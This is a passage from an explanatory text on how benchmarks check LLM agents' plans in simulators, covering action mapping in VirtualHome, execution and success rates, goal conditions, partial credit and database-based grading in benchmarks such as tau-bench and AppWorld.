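Huang and colleagues wanted to accept ordinary language, so they listed all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allowed and replaced each step the LLM wrote with the most similar one. They measured similarity with a smaller language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. This made many more plans executable. However, the method did poorly on instructions that combined several actions, and some tasks needed actions that VirtualHome didn't have.

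In the kitchen, a mapping like this could cause both kinds of error. If an agent wrote "open the cupboard and take out your phone", the nearest action would probably be "open", which ignores the phone. If it wrote "put the mug in the dishwasher", the nearest action might be "put mug", which places the mug in the cupboard, so the agent would get credit for a correct step even though the kitchen has no dishwasher. If it wrote "open the cupboard and pick up the mug" as one step, the mapping would keep only one of the two actions, and a correct plan would fail.

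A second LLM can do the translation instead. Stein and colleagues give theirs a list of the actions and objects and up to five examples. This helps when English and PDDL put names in a different order. In one of their domains, the PDDL action for driving a truck lists the truck, the starting point, the destination and the city, but the English sentence mentions the city before the destination. A program that copied the names in order would give the city as the destination. However, an LLM may correct the plan while translating it, for example by adding a forgotten "open". Stein and colleagues translate offline plans line by line, which should make this less likely.

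Whatever the method, the log should include the agent's original text as well as the extracted actions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a failure came from the plan or from the extraction.

### Kinds of simulator

The kitchen simulator is a symbolic state machine, meaning it stores a list of facts and changes them by explicit rules. Other simulators store different things, which affects what they can check.

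| Kind | What it stores | What it can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic state machine | facts or device settings | every precondition and goal condition in its rules | anything the rules leave out |
| Physics-based home | shapes, positions and movements | reach, collisions, whether an object fits | conditions such as "clean", unless someone adds a rule |
| Software sandbox | files and database records | whether a call works and which records it changes | company policies that the software doesn't enforce |
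| LLM imitating an environment | a description in text | almost any action someone can describe | no fixed rules keep its answers consistent |

Suppose the plate is too wide for the cupboard. Plan A would still pass in the symbolic kitchen, because none of the kitchen's facts concern size. A physics-based simulator would show that the plate doesn't fit, provided someone had modelled both shapes accurately.

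Symbolic simulators can still represent quite complicated places. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated smart homes with up to 135 devices. When an agent sends a command, the simulator checks that the device has that operation and that the settings are of the right type and within the allowed range. It rejects invalid commands and leaves the home unchanged. These checks mostly concern the command itself, whereas the kitchen's preconditions depend on what the robot has already done. A plan can therefore consist entirely of accepted commands and still leave the wrong lights on, so the test of the final state does more of the work. (SimuHome, another smart-home simulator, also models the passing of time.)

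A software sandbox is a private copy of an application where an agent can make real changes without affecting anyone. It is usually closer to the agent's eventual job than a symbolic model is, but its rules are spread through the application's code. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that benchmarks built on websites, software and households typically check success with scripts or tests of the final state. Reaching the goal then doesn't show that every action was allowed, and a failure may come from a fragile interface instead of a bad plan. They chose PDDL for these reasons, accepting that it is less realistic.

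A tester can use an LLM as the simulator by describing the environment in a prompt and having the LLM write what happens after each action. This takes much less work than building a sandbox. But no program checks the preconditions, so the LLM might let the one-gripper robot open the cupboard while it is holding the mug.

### Starting from the same state

For a fair comparison, every plan must start from the same state. If the grader runs plan A successfully and then runs it again without resetting the kitchen, the second run fails at step 2. The robot opens the cupboard and tries to pick up the mug from the table, but the first run already put the mug in the cupboard.

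Resetting a symbolic simulator means loading a short list of facts. In a software sandbox, the tester has to restore the files, the database, and often the clock, since "book a table for tomorrow" has a different correct result each day. Live websites are even harder to reset because other people keep changing them.

A simulator is deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result. VAL is deterministic for a given description and plan, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues can rebuild the current state by rerunning all the earlier actions. If actions had random results, the rerun might end in a different state.

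Some simulators deliberately include chance. Suppose the kitchen robot's grip slips on one pick in ten, leaving the object on the table. Plan A has two picks and no second attempts, so it succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and a single run could succeed or fail. The tester can make the run repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but then every run has the same outcome. Running the plan many times with different random numbers and reporting the share of successes gives a better estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

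An agent may write a different plan each time, even when the simulator is deterministic. Stein and colleagues averaged their LLM results over five runs. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran each combination of model and method once on each task. They turned down the models' randomness in almost all cases, but noted that commercial models can still vary at that setting.

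## Measuring whether a plan can be executed

A simulator's log records which actions worked and which failed. To compare agents, a benchmark has to turn many of these logs into one rate, and there are several ways to do it.

### Three ways to count

Take a plan with $T$ actions. Let $k$ be the number of actions the simulator carries out before the first failure, so that $k = T$ if nothing fails. Let $m$ be the total number it carries out if it skips each failed action and tries the next one. Over $N$ plans, the share that are fully executable is

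$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [k_i = T_i]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The other two rates give partial credit. The share of a plan's actions that work before the first failure is $k/T$, and the share that work when the simulator skips failures is $m/T$. Skipping can only raise the score, because $m$ is never smaller than $k$.

| Plan | Fully executable | Before first failure | Failures skipped | Valid |
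|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6/6 | 6/6 | yes |
| B | yes | 6/6 | 6/6 | yes |
| C | no | 1/6 | 1/6 | no |
| D | yes | 8/8 | 8/8 | yes |
| E | yes | 5/5 | 5/5 | no |
| F | no | 1/7 | 6/7 | no |

Four of these six kitchen plans (67%) are fully executable. The average share of steps executed is 72% if the count stops at the first failure and 84% if the simulator skips failed steps and continues. Half of the plans are valid, because E is executable but misses the goal.

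C and F both fail at step 2, so they score about the same if counting stops there. Skipping the failed step and continuing gives them different scores, because the robot in C is stuck, while the robot in F has only tried to open a cupboard that was already open. But both partial scores also depend on where in the plan a mistake occurs. In plan G (open, pick mug, put mug, close, pick plate, put plate), the robot ends up stuck as in C, holding the plate in front of a closed cupboard, but G scores 5/6 on both measures because only the last step fails.

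An empty plan has no action that could fail, so it counts as fully executable. An agent that submitted nothing would therefore score 100% on the first measure in every task. An empty plan's partial scores are 0/0, so the grader has to assign them a value.

Partial scores are common in recent work. The main measure in *SAGE* (2026), a system that checks and repairs household plans, is the share of a plan's steps that the 3D household simulator AI2-THOR accepts. *SCOPE* (2026), a work on planning in open-ended environments, averages over the steps of all plans together instead of scoring each plan separately, which gives long plans more weight. For C and D, averaging the two plans' scores gives 58%, while pooling their steps gives 64%, since 9 of the 14 actions work.

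Most plans can fail even when a large majority of their actions work. If each action works independently with probability $p$, a plan of $T$ actions is fully executable with probability $p^T$. With $p = 0.95$, this is 74% for a six-action plan like A and 32% for the 22 actions needed to put away ten objects.

Real failures aren't independent, though. *ReCAPA* (2026), which presents a method for correcting an agent's course during a task, compares the risk of an error ten steps after an agent's first error with the risk at a similar point in a run that has had no errors. In one household simulator, the difference was more than 45 percentage points for Claude 4 Sonnet, about 30 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5, and 8 for ReCAPA's method. When errors cluster like this, more plans finish without any than $p^T$ predicts, so neither rate can replace the other.

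### Executability and correctness in VirtualHome

Reporting executability alongside a separate measure of correctness goes back to the 2022 VirtualHome study by Huang and colleagues. They wanted both measures because a plan can easily satisfy one without the other. A program that makes the character wander around the house runs without errors but achieves nothing. The simulator may also be unable to interpret a person's written instructions, even when they are sensible.

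The researchers tested each LLM on 88 held-out household tasks. Each prompt contained one worked example of a different task and the name of the new task, such as "make breakfast", but no description of the home. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse it and every action's preconditions held. The researchers averaged the results over the 88 tasks and all seven VirtualHome homes. To measure correctness, they asked ten people per model to judge, yes or no, whether the steps would complete the task. They also measured each plan's overlap with human-written programs, using the longest common subsequence (LCS).

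| Plans from | Executable | Correct (human raters) | LCS overlap | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 39.40% | 29.25% | 7.78% | 4.24 |
| Codex 12B | 18.07% | 64.87% | 16.97% | 7.22 |
| GPT-3 175B | 7.79% | 77.86% | 17.82% | 9.72 |
| Codex 12B, mapped | 78.57% | 54.88% | 24.72% | 7.13 |
| GPT-3 175B, mapped | 73.05% | 66.13% | 24.09% | 7.36 |
| People | 100% | 70.05% | – | 9.66 |

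(The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.)

Raters judged plain GPT-3's plans the best, but those plans scored lowest in the simulator. The raters even preferred them to plans written by people, who were at a disadvantage because they had to build their programs from a fixed list of actions.

In the "mapped" rows, the researchers replaced each step with the most similar action that VirtualHome allowed. GPT-3's executability rose from 7.79% to 73.05%, so wording caused much of the original failure. The timing of the replacement also mattered. In the full method, the LLM saw each replaced step before writing the next one, and the worked example came from the most similar known task. When the researchers let GPT-3 finish the whole plan before replacing the steps, executability was only 40.10%.

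GPT-3's correctness fell by almost 12 points with mapping. The standard errors across the ten raters were 6.4 and 8.4 points, so the drop could be partly chance, but Codex's correctness also fell by 10 points. Huang and colleagues also found that some mapped plans stopped too early.

Executability scores can mislead, as the results for small models show. GPT-2's plans were executable five times as often as plain GPT-3's, but most of the executable plans from small models repeated the prompt's worked example, which was for another task. Others were very short, such as a plan for "go to sleep" whose only step was "go to bed". Short plans have fewer preconditions to violate, and some raters accepted them too, because people fill in obvious steps without noticing.

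Copying earned GPT-2 a score of only 7.78% on overlap with human programs, measured by longest common subsequence (LCS). But LCS was a poor way to rank the better models. Mapped Codex beat plain GPT-3 on LCS by 24.72% to 17.82%, while the raters put plain GPT-3 ahead by 23 points. The mapped plans used the same fixed phrases as the human programs, which raised their overlap whether or not they made sense. LCS scores also shouldn't be judged against a maximum of 1. The highest overlap found between different people's programs for the same task was 0.489, so a score of 0.25 is about half of what a person could expect to get.

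The combined measure is the share of plans that were both executable and correct, where a plan counted as correct if at least 70% of the raters accepted it. Even among the 88 human programs, all of which ran, only 58 (65.91%) met both criteria.

### What stopped the plan

An execution rate doesn't show why a plan failed, such as whether the agent forgot to open the fridge or misspelt "fridge". *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that sorts failures by cause. In one part, action sequencing, an LLM is given a starting state and a goal and must write a complete plan. This part has 338 tasks in VirtualHome, where reference plans average 8.76 steps, and 100 in BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities, where they average 14.6. BEHAVIOR had no explicit transition model for actions at this level, so the researchers wrote a symbolic simulator with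 30 actions.

Their checker recognises seven kinds of error. The first three concern the text of the plan and the other four concern the state.

| Error | What the checker finds | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | output not in the required format | the list breaks off in the middle of an action |
| Invented name | an action or object the environment lacks | pick fork |
| Wrong argument count | too many or too few objects | pick mug plate |
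| Unsuited object | the object doesn't allow the action | pick cupboard |
| Additional step | the action's effect already holds | open an open cupboard |
| Missing step | a precondition fails and has never held | put mug, with the cupboard never opened |
| Wrong order | a precondition fails but held earlier | plan C, step 2 |

For errors in the state, the checker first tests whether the object allows the action, then whether the effect already holds, and then whether the preconditions hold. If a precondition doesn't hold, the checker looks through the earlier states to see whether it held before. In plan C, "open" fails because the gripper is full, but the gripper was empty at the start, so the checker labels the error "wrong order". This label is fair because the robot should have opened the cupboard first.

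The labels are still rules of thumb. Suppose a plan goes open, pick mug, pick plate, put plate, close. The robot never puts the mug down, so "pick plate" fails because the gripper is full. The checker would call this "wrong order" as well, because the gripper was empty earlier, but the plan needs an extra step and reordering the existing ones wouldn't help.

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested 18 LLMs. These are some of the results for action sequencing, in per cent:

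| Model | VirtualHome: executed | VirtualHome: succeeded | BEHAVIOR: executed | BEHAVIOR: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.7 | 24.9 | 20 | 16 |
| Mistral Large | 84.6 | 78.4 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.5 | 53 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 | 76.1 | 69 | 60 |
| o1-preview | 72.5 | 65.2 | 91 | 81 |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern of errors is still useful. Missing steps were the main problem. On BEHAVIOR, they stopped 36% of GPT-4o's plans, compared with 9% for steps in the wrong order and 1% each for invented names and unsuited objects. Typically, the plan left out opening a container before taking something out of it, or wetting a brush before cleaning a stain with it.

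The breakdown also explains why o1-preview did much better on BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome, even though BEHAVIOR's plans are longer and most models did worse on it. In VirtualHome, 6.6% of o1-preview's plans didn't parse and 11.5% contained invented names, which accounts for about two-thirds of its failures. On BEHAVIOR it made neither mistake. Its trouble in VirtualHome was therefore mostly with writing plans in the form the simulator required, rather than with planning short household tasks, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two execution rates alone.

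### Whether an unnecessary step is a failure

Li, Zhao and colleagues list additional steps among the runtime errors, giving the example that an agent can't switch on a light that is already on. Their figures suggest that the benchmark applies a more lenient rule. In another part of the benchmark, the LLM writes a series of intermediate states and a search program fills in the actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's execution rate in that part was 92.0% in VirtualHome, but 24.6% of its outputs contained an additional step. Both figures can be right only if many outputs with an additional step still counted as executed.

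Under a strict rule, the 92.0% could fall as low as 67.4%. For action sequencing, GPT-4o's 81.3% in VirtualHome could fall only to 79.0%. Additional steps were common in the first case because some goals were already met at the start and the LLMs planned to achieve them anyway.

As with plan F, the best rule depends on what the real system would do. If a lamp has a single push button, a second press turns it off, and the simulator should do the same. The plan then fails the goal test because the lamp is off. It makes sense to fail the plan at the step itself when the real system would refuse the action, as when a program tries to delete a file that no longer exists. Whichever rule a benchmark uses, publishing the rate of additional steps separately lets readers estimate the results under the other rule.

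### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most direct follow-up is a competition that used the same benchmark with new tasks. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on a hidden set of 4,745 task instructions. The Gemini 2.5 Pro row shows the model's results without any special preparation, and the other rows show the results of prize-winning teams. All figures are percentages.

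| System | VirtualHome: executed | VirtualHome: succeeded | BEHAVIOR: executed | BEHAVIOR: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9 | 67.6 | 80 | 72 |
| CtrlAct | 83.6 | 71.6 | 96 | 85 |
| SingaX | 92.0 | 81.9 | 91 | 85 |
| AxisTilted2 | 94.3 | 82.6 | 99 | 98 |

The winning team, AxisTilted2, had an LLM write plans and ran them through the competition's checker. If the checker found an error, the LLM received the error log and tried again, up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the plans that passed. On BEHAVIOR, one of these models, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 98% task success, 26 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

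Such a small model probably did well because it had learned this simulator's rules, not because it plans better in general. SingaX got much of the same benefit without training by turning error logs into short instructions, such as to open anything closed before interacting with it. Bao and colleagues think the models' main weakness is a mismatch between how people describe tasks and the steps simulators require, since people say "put the milk in the fridge" without mentioning opening the door. If so, an unprepared model's low execution rate may reflect unfamiliar rules more than an inability to plan. The competition's 2026 edition, announced in Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, uses only VirtualHome, where there was more room to improve.

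Newer models without special preparation haven't always beaten the older results. *ReCAPA* reports an execution rate of 75% and a success rate of 68% for Claude 4 Sonnet on BEHAVIOR action sequencing, below o1-preview's 91% and 81%. The paper's own method reached 84% and 77%.

*Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested two small models on the VirtualHome tasks. The method takes five outputs from the model, discards those with a broken format or invented actions, and picks the most common of the remaining plans. It raised OpenPangu-7B's execution rate from 17.70% to 34.10% and its success rate from 14.43% to 32.59%. Parsing errors fell from 8.85% to 0.74% and invented names from 12.46% to 5.93%, but missing steps rose from 51.80% to 58.52%.

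That rise doesn't necessarily mean the plans got worse. A checker can't detect a missing step in a plan it can't parse, so once the format is right, some plans that would have been counted as format errors are counted as missing a step instead. Whenever each plan gets only one error label, a fall in one category can raise the count in another.

Format errors can also hide good plans. *ASPERA* (2025) tests plans written as computer programs, which have to import the tools they use. OpenAI's o3 often got the imports wrong. When the researchers corrected these lines by hand, its task success rose by 6.26%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 10.27%. Whether to forgive such mistakes depends on the purpose of the test. A program with a bad import doesn't run, but the import is much easier to fix than a plan that leaves the robot stuck.

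### Executable in one simulator, impossible in another

Execution rates also depend on how much the simulator checks. VirtualHome lets a character wash something without holding a cleaning tool, while Li, Zhao and colleagues' simulator for BEHAVIOR requires the tool. A plan that leaves out the tool could therefore run in VirtualHome and fail in BEHAVIOR. Part of the gap between GPT-4o's 81.3% in VirtualHome and 53% in BEHAVIOR comes from these stricter preconditions and part from BEHAVIOR's longer tasks, but nobody has separated the two effects.

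*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), which compares several planning methods on two household scenes, reports a more extreme case. One method, NL2HLTL2PLAN, first plans on a simplified grid. It produced plans that succeeded on the grid, but none of them led to a successful run in AI2-THOR. The failures came from converting grid movements into actions AI2-THOR accepts. The researchers built that conversion step themselves, so the result may be unfair to the original method. It still shows that a plan can succeed in a simplified model and fail in another environment.

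*SAGE* measures both the share of steps that AI2-THOR accepts and the share whose preconditions hold in a separate symbolic description of the home. If the two scores differ, either the description or the connection to the simulator probably needs fixing.

### From executing to succeeding

A valid plan has to be executable, so a low execution rate means a low success rate. A high execution rate doesn't guarantee success, as plan E shows. Deleting the first failed step and everything after it makes any failing plan executable. For example, plan C shortened to "pick mug" scores 1/1, but the robot gets no further than before.

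This ceiling holds only if the grader requires full execution. Under the skip rule, plan F passes without executing fully. Some of Command R's plans may have passed the same way. Command R was another of the 18 models that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested, and its success rate in VirtualHome was 44.9% while its execution rate was 44.3%, which is impossible if every successful plan ran to the end. The difference is small enough that it could be a misprint.

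The gap between execution rate and success rate varies a lot. For AxisTilted2, it was one percentage point on BEHAVIOR and almost 12 in VirtualHome. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 8 and 14. Mistral Large had a 17-point gap on BEHAVIOR in 2024, which means that about a third of its executable plans missed the goal. OpenPangu-7B with voting had a gap of less than two points, but only because most of its plans failed before the goal could be tested.

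Execution rates are therefore poor substitutes for success rates, even for ranking models on a single test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had an execution rate of 81.3% in VirtualHome, but Claude's success rate was nearly five percentage points higher. On BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o led Mistral Large by only three points in execution but by 14 in success.

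## Checking whether the goal was reached

A plan can run to completion without reaching the goal, as plan E does, so the grader also has to check whether the goal was reached.

### Testing the final state

Let the goal conditions be $g_1, \ldots, g_m$. An executable plan passes if all of them are true in the final state $s_T$:

$$\text{success} = [g_1(s_T)] \times [g_2(s_T)] \times \cdots \times [g_m(s_T)]$$

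The brackets work as before, so one unmet condition makes the whole product 0. The formula includes the final state but none of the actions, so plans A, B and D all pass despite their different routes.

The final state can vary too if the goal specifies only part of it. Suppose the only goal in the kitchen example were to have the mug in the cupboard. Six of the 16 states would satisfy it, because the plate could be in any of three places and the cupboard could be open or closed.

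A more lenient grader could pass a plan if the goal held at any point during the run. Li, Zhao and colleagues define success this way for goals about the state. With an extra "open" at the end, plan A would pass under this rule because the goal held after step 6, but it would fail a test of the final state because the cupboard is open. Testing the final state is usually better for household jobs, since most people want the cupboard to stay closed. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2025) tests robots that share housework with a person. Its graders receive the whole sequence of states, and each grader specifies which conditions must still hold at the end.

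Choosing the conditions takes some care. One recorded run of "turn on light" in VirtualHome ended with the light on and the character sitting on a chair. Li, Zhao and colleagues kept the light being on as a goal condition but left out the character sitting on the chair, which had nothing to do with the task.

A goal condition can also be stricter than the instruction suggests. In BEHAVIOR, the goal for cleaning sneakers includes having the shoes on the floor. When the researchers asked LLMs to work out the goal conditions from the instruction, every model missed this one. An agent that knew only the instruction could clean the shoes, leave them on a table and fail. The prompt in the action-sequencing tests avoids this problem by listing the goal conditions in words.

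### Goals that several arrangements satisfy

BEHAVIOR's goals can contain quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for all", "there exists" and "exactly two". One goal asks for apples and jars to be paired, with each apple inside its own jar. With two of each, there are two ways to do this:

- apple 1 in jar 1 and apple 2 in jar 2
- apple 2 in jar 1 and apple 1 in jar 2

Li, Zhao and colleagues call each of these a goal option. They counted an average of 6.7 individual conditions and 4,164.4 goal options per BEHAVIOR task. A few tasks could account for most of that average, because $n$ apples and $n$ jars can be paired in $n!$ ways. One task with nine pairs would have 362,880 options and add about 3,629 to the average over 100 tasks.

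If the task is to put each apple in its own jar, many final states can be correct. A grader that accepted only one stored final state would reject nearly every correct result, the same problem that comes from accepting only a single reference plan. The grader can avoid this by checking that every apple is in a jar and that no two apples share one.

Some instructions are ambiguous. In one *PARTNR* task, the robot must put two plants next to each other on "the shelf", but the room has two shelves. The grader accepts either shelf for each plant and separately tests whether the plants are side by side. Chang and colleagues had an LLM write these graders for 100,000 tasks, using 1,000 human-corrected examples as a guide. If the LLM had listed only one shelf, the grader would have wrongly failed robots that used the other.

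### Partial credit

Because one unmet condition fails the whole plan, long goals are harder to satisfy. In BEHAVIOR, success rates fell from around 60% on tasks with fewer than five goal conditions to below 40% on tasks with more than ten. A partial score separates near misses from complete failures by giving the share of conditions met at the end:

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} [g_j(s_T)]$$

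*PARTNR* reports a share like this as "percent complete" and counts a task as a success only at 100%.

The first score column below gives the formula's result for some kitchen plans. If an action fails, the simulator stops and the grader tests the state at that point.

| Plan | All conditions | Only conditions false at the start | Net progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1 |
| C | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0 |
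| E | 2/3 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| F | 0/3 | 0/2 | −1/2 |
| G | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Empty plan | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

The empty plan scores 1/3 because the cupboard starts closed. Plan C, which leaves the robot stuck with a mug in its gripper, also scores 1/3. Plan F scores lower than both because it opens the cupboard and then stops. Even plan A drops to 0/3 after its first step and doesn't rise above 1/3 until step 5.

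The usual remedy is to count only the conditions that were false at the start. In the kitchen, these are the two about the mug and the plate, so C and the empty plan now score zero. But E scores 2/2, the same as A, because its one mistake, leaving open a cupboard that started closed, is no longer counted.

Net progress corrects both problems. It is the number of conditions met at the end minus the number met at the start, divided by the number unmet at the start. E gets half credit because it met two conditions and broke one. The score can be negative, as it is for F, and is undefined if the whole goal already holds at the start. With any of these partial scores, the grader still needs to check whether all the conditions are met to decide whether the plan passes.

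When a goal can be met in several ways, Li, Zhao and colleagues score the plan against each one and keep the highest score. For example, if the goal is to put one apple in each of two jars and the agent puts both in jar 1, each possible pairing of apples with jars has one apple in the right place, so the plan scores 1/2.

Partial credit also depends on how plans that stop early are scored. GPT-4o completed 47% of the BEHAVIOR tasks and met 46.5% of the goal conditions. If its failed plans had kept credit for what they achieved before stopping, the second figure would probably have been noticeably higher. The partial score therefore added little information, even though many of the failed plans may have been close to working.

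### Goals that leave no trace

Some tasks don't change the state. After a robot pets a cat, the cat and the robot may be where they were before. In VirtualHome, "read" requires the character to hold something readable but has no effects. A test of the final state can't distinguish an agent that did these things from one that didn't.

Li, Zhao and colleagues handle such tasks with goals about the trajectory. Of the 801 goals they wrote for VirtualHome, 162 require an action, such as touching the cat. They write the full goal as a list of required actions followed by conditions on the state, joined by the operator "then":

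$$a_1 \text{ then } a_2 \text{ then } \cdots \text{ then } (p_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge p_\ell)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and". To evaluate "then", the grader looks for a place to cut the trajectory $T$ in two:

$$\text{eval}(\phi_1 \text{ then } \phi_2, T) = \exists k.\; \phi_1(T_{\le k}) \wedge \phi_2(T_{>k})$$

In words, $\phi_1$ must be true at some step and $\phi_2$ must be true at a later step. Other steps can come in between, so the agent can take any route that includes the required actions in the right order.

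The "then" operator works differently for actions and states. Plan A satisfies the goal "put mug then put plate", but plan B doesn't, because it puts the plate away first. Plan B does satisfy "mug in cupboard then plate in cupboard", since the mug is in the cupboard after step 5 and the plate is still there after step 6. A fact about the state can stay true long after the action that caused it, so a goal that requires a particular order of actions has to name them.

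Models met goals that required an action less often than goals about the state of the simulated world. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 87.8% of goals about a single object's state, 83.3% of goals about how objects relate to one another, and 60.8% of goals that required an action.

A test author can add a fact such as "cat petted" to the simulator and have the petting action make it true, so that the ordinary final-state test works. Another approach is to test for milestones during the run as well as at the end. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox does this for tool-using agents.

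Other goals concern what will happen after the run. A user might ask a smart home to turn on the hallway lights whenever a sensor detects motion. The correct response is to save a rule, and the lights don't change yet. *SMH-Bench* first checks whether the rule would trigger at the same times, or under the same device states, as the correct rule, and then whether its actions have the right results. This was one of the hardest categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got at most 70.7% of these tasks right, compared with about 95% of simple commands.

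### Comparing databases

An agent that works through software mostly changes records, so the simulator's state is a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives LLM agents customer-service jobs at a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with a second LLM playing the customer. The agent uses tools to read and change the database, and it must follow a policy document.

For each task, the benchmark stores a reference plan made up of the correct write actions, meaning the calls that change the database. Running these actions from the start state produces the correct final database. The check compares only the final databases, and the agent's must be identical to the correct one.

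In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent can look up orders and prices in any sequence and use any wording in its messages. It passes the database test only if it returns the bottle, sends the refund to the right credit card, and changes nothing else.

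Comparing the final state with one stored state passes any plan that ends in that state and fails all others. This would work for the original kitchen goal, which exactly one state satisfies. If the goal were only to have the mug in the cupboard, six states would satisfy it, and the comparison would reject five of them.

Yao and colleagues therefore tried to write tasks with only one possible outcome, by including preferences such as the payment method in the customer's instructions. They also ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each shop task and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. A few ambiguities remained. For example, while making a Japanese version, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026, *J-tau*) found tasks in which the agent has to guess which of several payment cards the task's author meant.

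Later versions use more than one kind of test. *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has tools and the agent has to explain how to use them. For these tasks the grader tests only specific conditions, such as whether the phone's service is connected, so the rest of the state can vary. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single target database for 97 banking tasks. The agent has to find the bank's rules, and some of its own tools, in a collection of 698 documents. A task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the current version, includes the banking tasks and corrects errors in the older tasks.

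Scores on the older tasks have risen a lot. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yano and colleagues report these results for newer models on the English tasks, after correcting an error in how the benchmark averaged its scores:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
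| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

Banking is still much harder. GPT-5.2 had the best result in Shi and colleagues' tests, at 25.5%. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%).

These are success rates for single attempts. A company with thousands of customers also needs to know whether an agent succeeds every time, since customers word the same request differently. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

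$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For an agent that succeeds six times out of eight, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o's average over the shop tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

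### Catching unwanted changes

A full comparison also detects unwanted changes. If the shop's agent returned the bottle and then cancelled an unrelated order, the final database would no longer match the expected one. A list of goal conditions would miss the cancellation unless one of the conditions covered that order.

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks goal conditions and also tests for changes that nobody asked for. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models as agents, describes 750 tasks, each of which the agent completes by writing code, typically about 50 lines with around ten calls to the apps. The grader then checks the final database against several statements that a person wrote for that task.

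Suppose the task is to pay a friend 20 dollars from either of two cards. One statement can check for a payment from either card, and another can check that no emails or playlists changed. An agent that paid the friend but also deleted some old emails would fail.

| Test of the final state | Accepts different correct results | Catches unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conditions only | yes, if the conditions allow them | only if they break a condition |
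| Goal conditions, with everything else unchanged | yes, if the conditions allow them | yes |
| Identical to one stored state | no | yes |

*SMH-Bench* applies the same idea to smart homes by requiring every device outside the task to stay unchanged. This matters in a large home, where an agent could turn off the right lamp along with several others.

Deciding what counts as "everything else" is difficult. A payment also lowers the card's balance and adds an entry to the transaction history, and the app may send a notification. The grader has to allow for all of these changes, or it will reject correct payments.

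### When the result is an answer

If a customer asks what a water bottle cost, neither a right nor a wrong answer changes the database. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a study of how agents deal with difficult customers, left out information requests for this reason. It kept 89 scenarios that involve making bookings, all from an older collection of dialogues.

*τ-bench* adds a second test, which checks the agent's answers to the user. The final score is the product of the database result and the answer result, each 0 or 1, so the agent must pass both. In the water bottle task, the customer asks how much money each option would save, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". This check is fast and always gives the same result, but it would fail an agent that wrote "54 dollars and 4 cents" and pass one that attached the two amounts to the wrong options.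 *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that in most tasks the main score now leaves out such checks on what the agent told the user.

*SMH-Bench* has GPT-5 judge whether an answer about the home is accurate. The verdicts agreed with those of human experts on 98% of 200 randomly chosen cases. That is a good result, although the judge had an easier job than one that grades whole plans, because the simulator can compute the correct answer to a question about the home. (SimuHome also requires certain queries to appear in the log, so a lucky guess isn't enough.)

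*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* has a similar problem with lookups, which don't change the state of a system. For single requests, it compares the structure of the agent's tool calls with a reference. For longer conversations, it runs the calls in simulated systems. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* lists vehicle controls, trading, travel booking and a file system among them. The grader checks the state of these systems and the responses to the agent's calls. If the user asks for a share price before deciding whether to buy, the state check alone would pass an agent that never looked it up. The response check catches this, but it makes the grade depend more on a reference, even though an agent could find the same information through a different call.

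BFCL V4, the current version, adds tests of web search, memory and format handling, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*. Qwen3.5-397B has the highest score in LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4*, at 72.9%, but that ranking covers only eight models, so it is weak evidence about which models are strongest.

### Tasks with no solution

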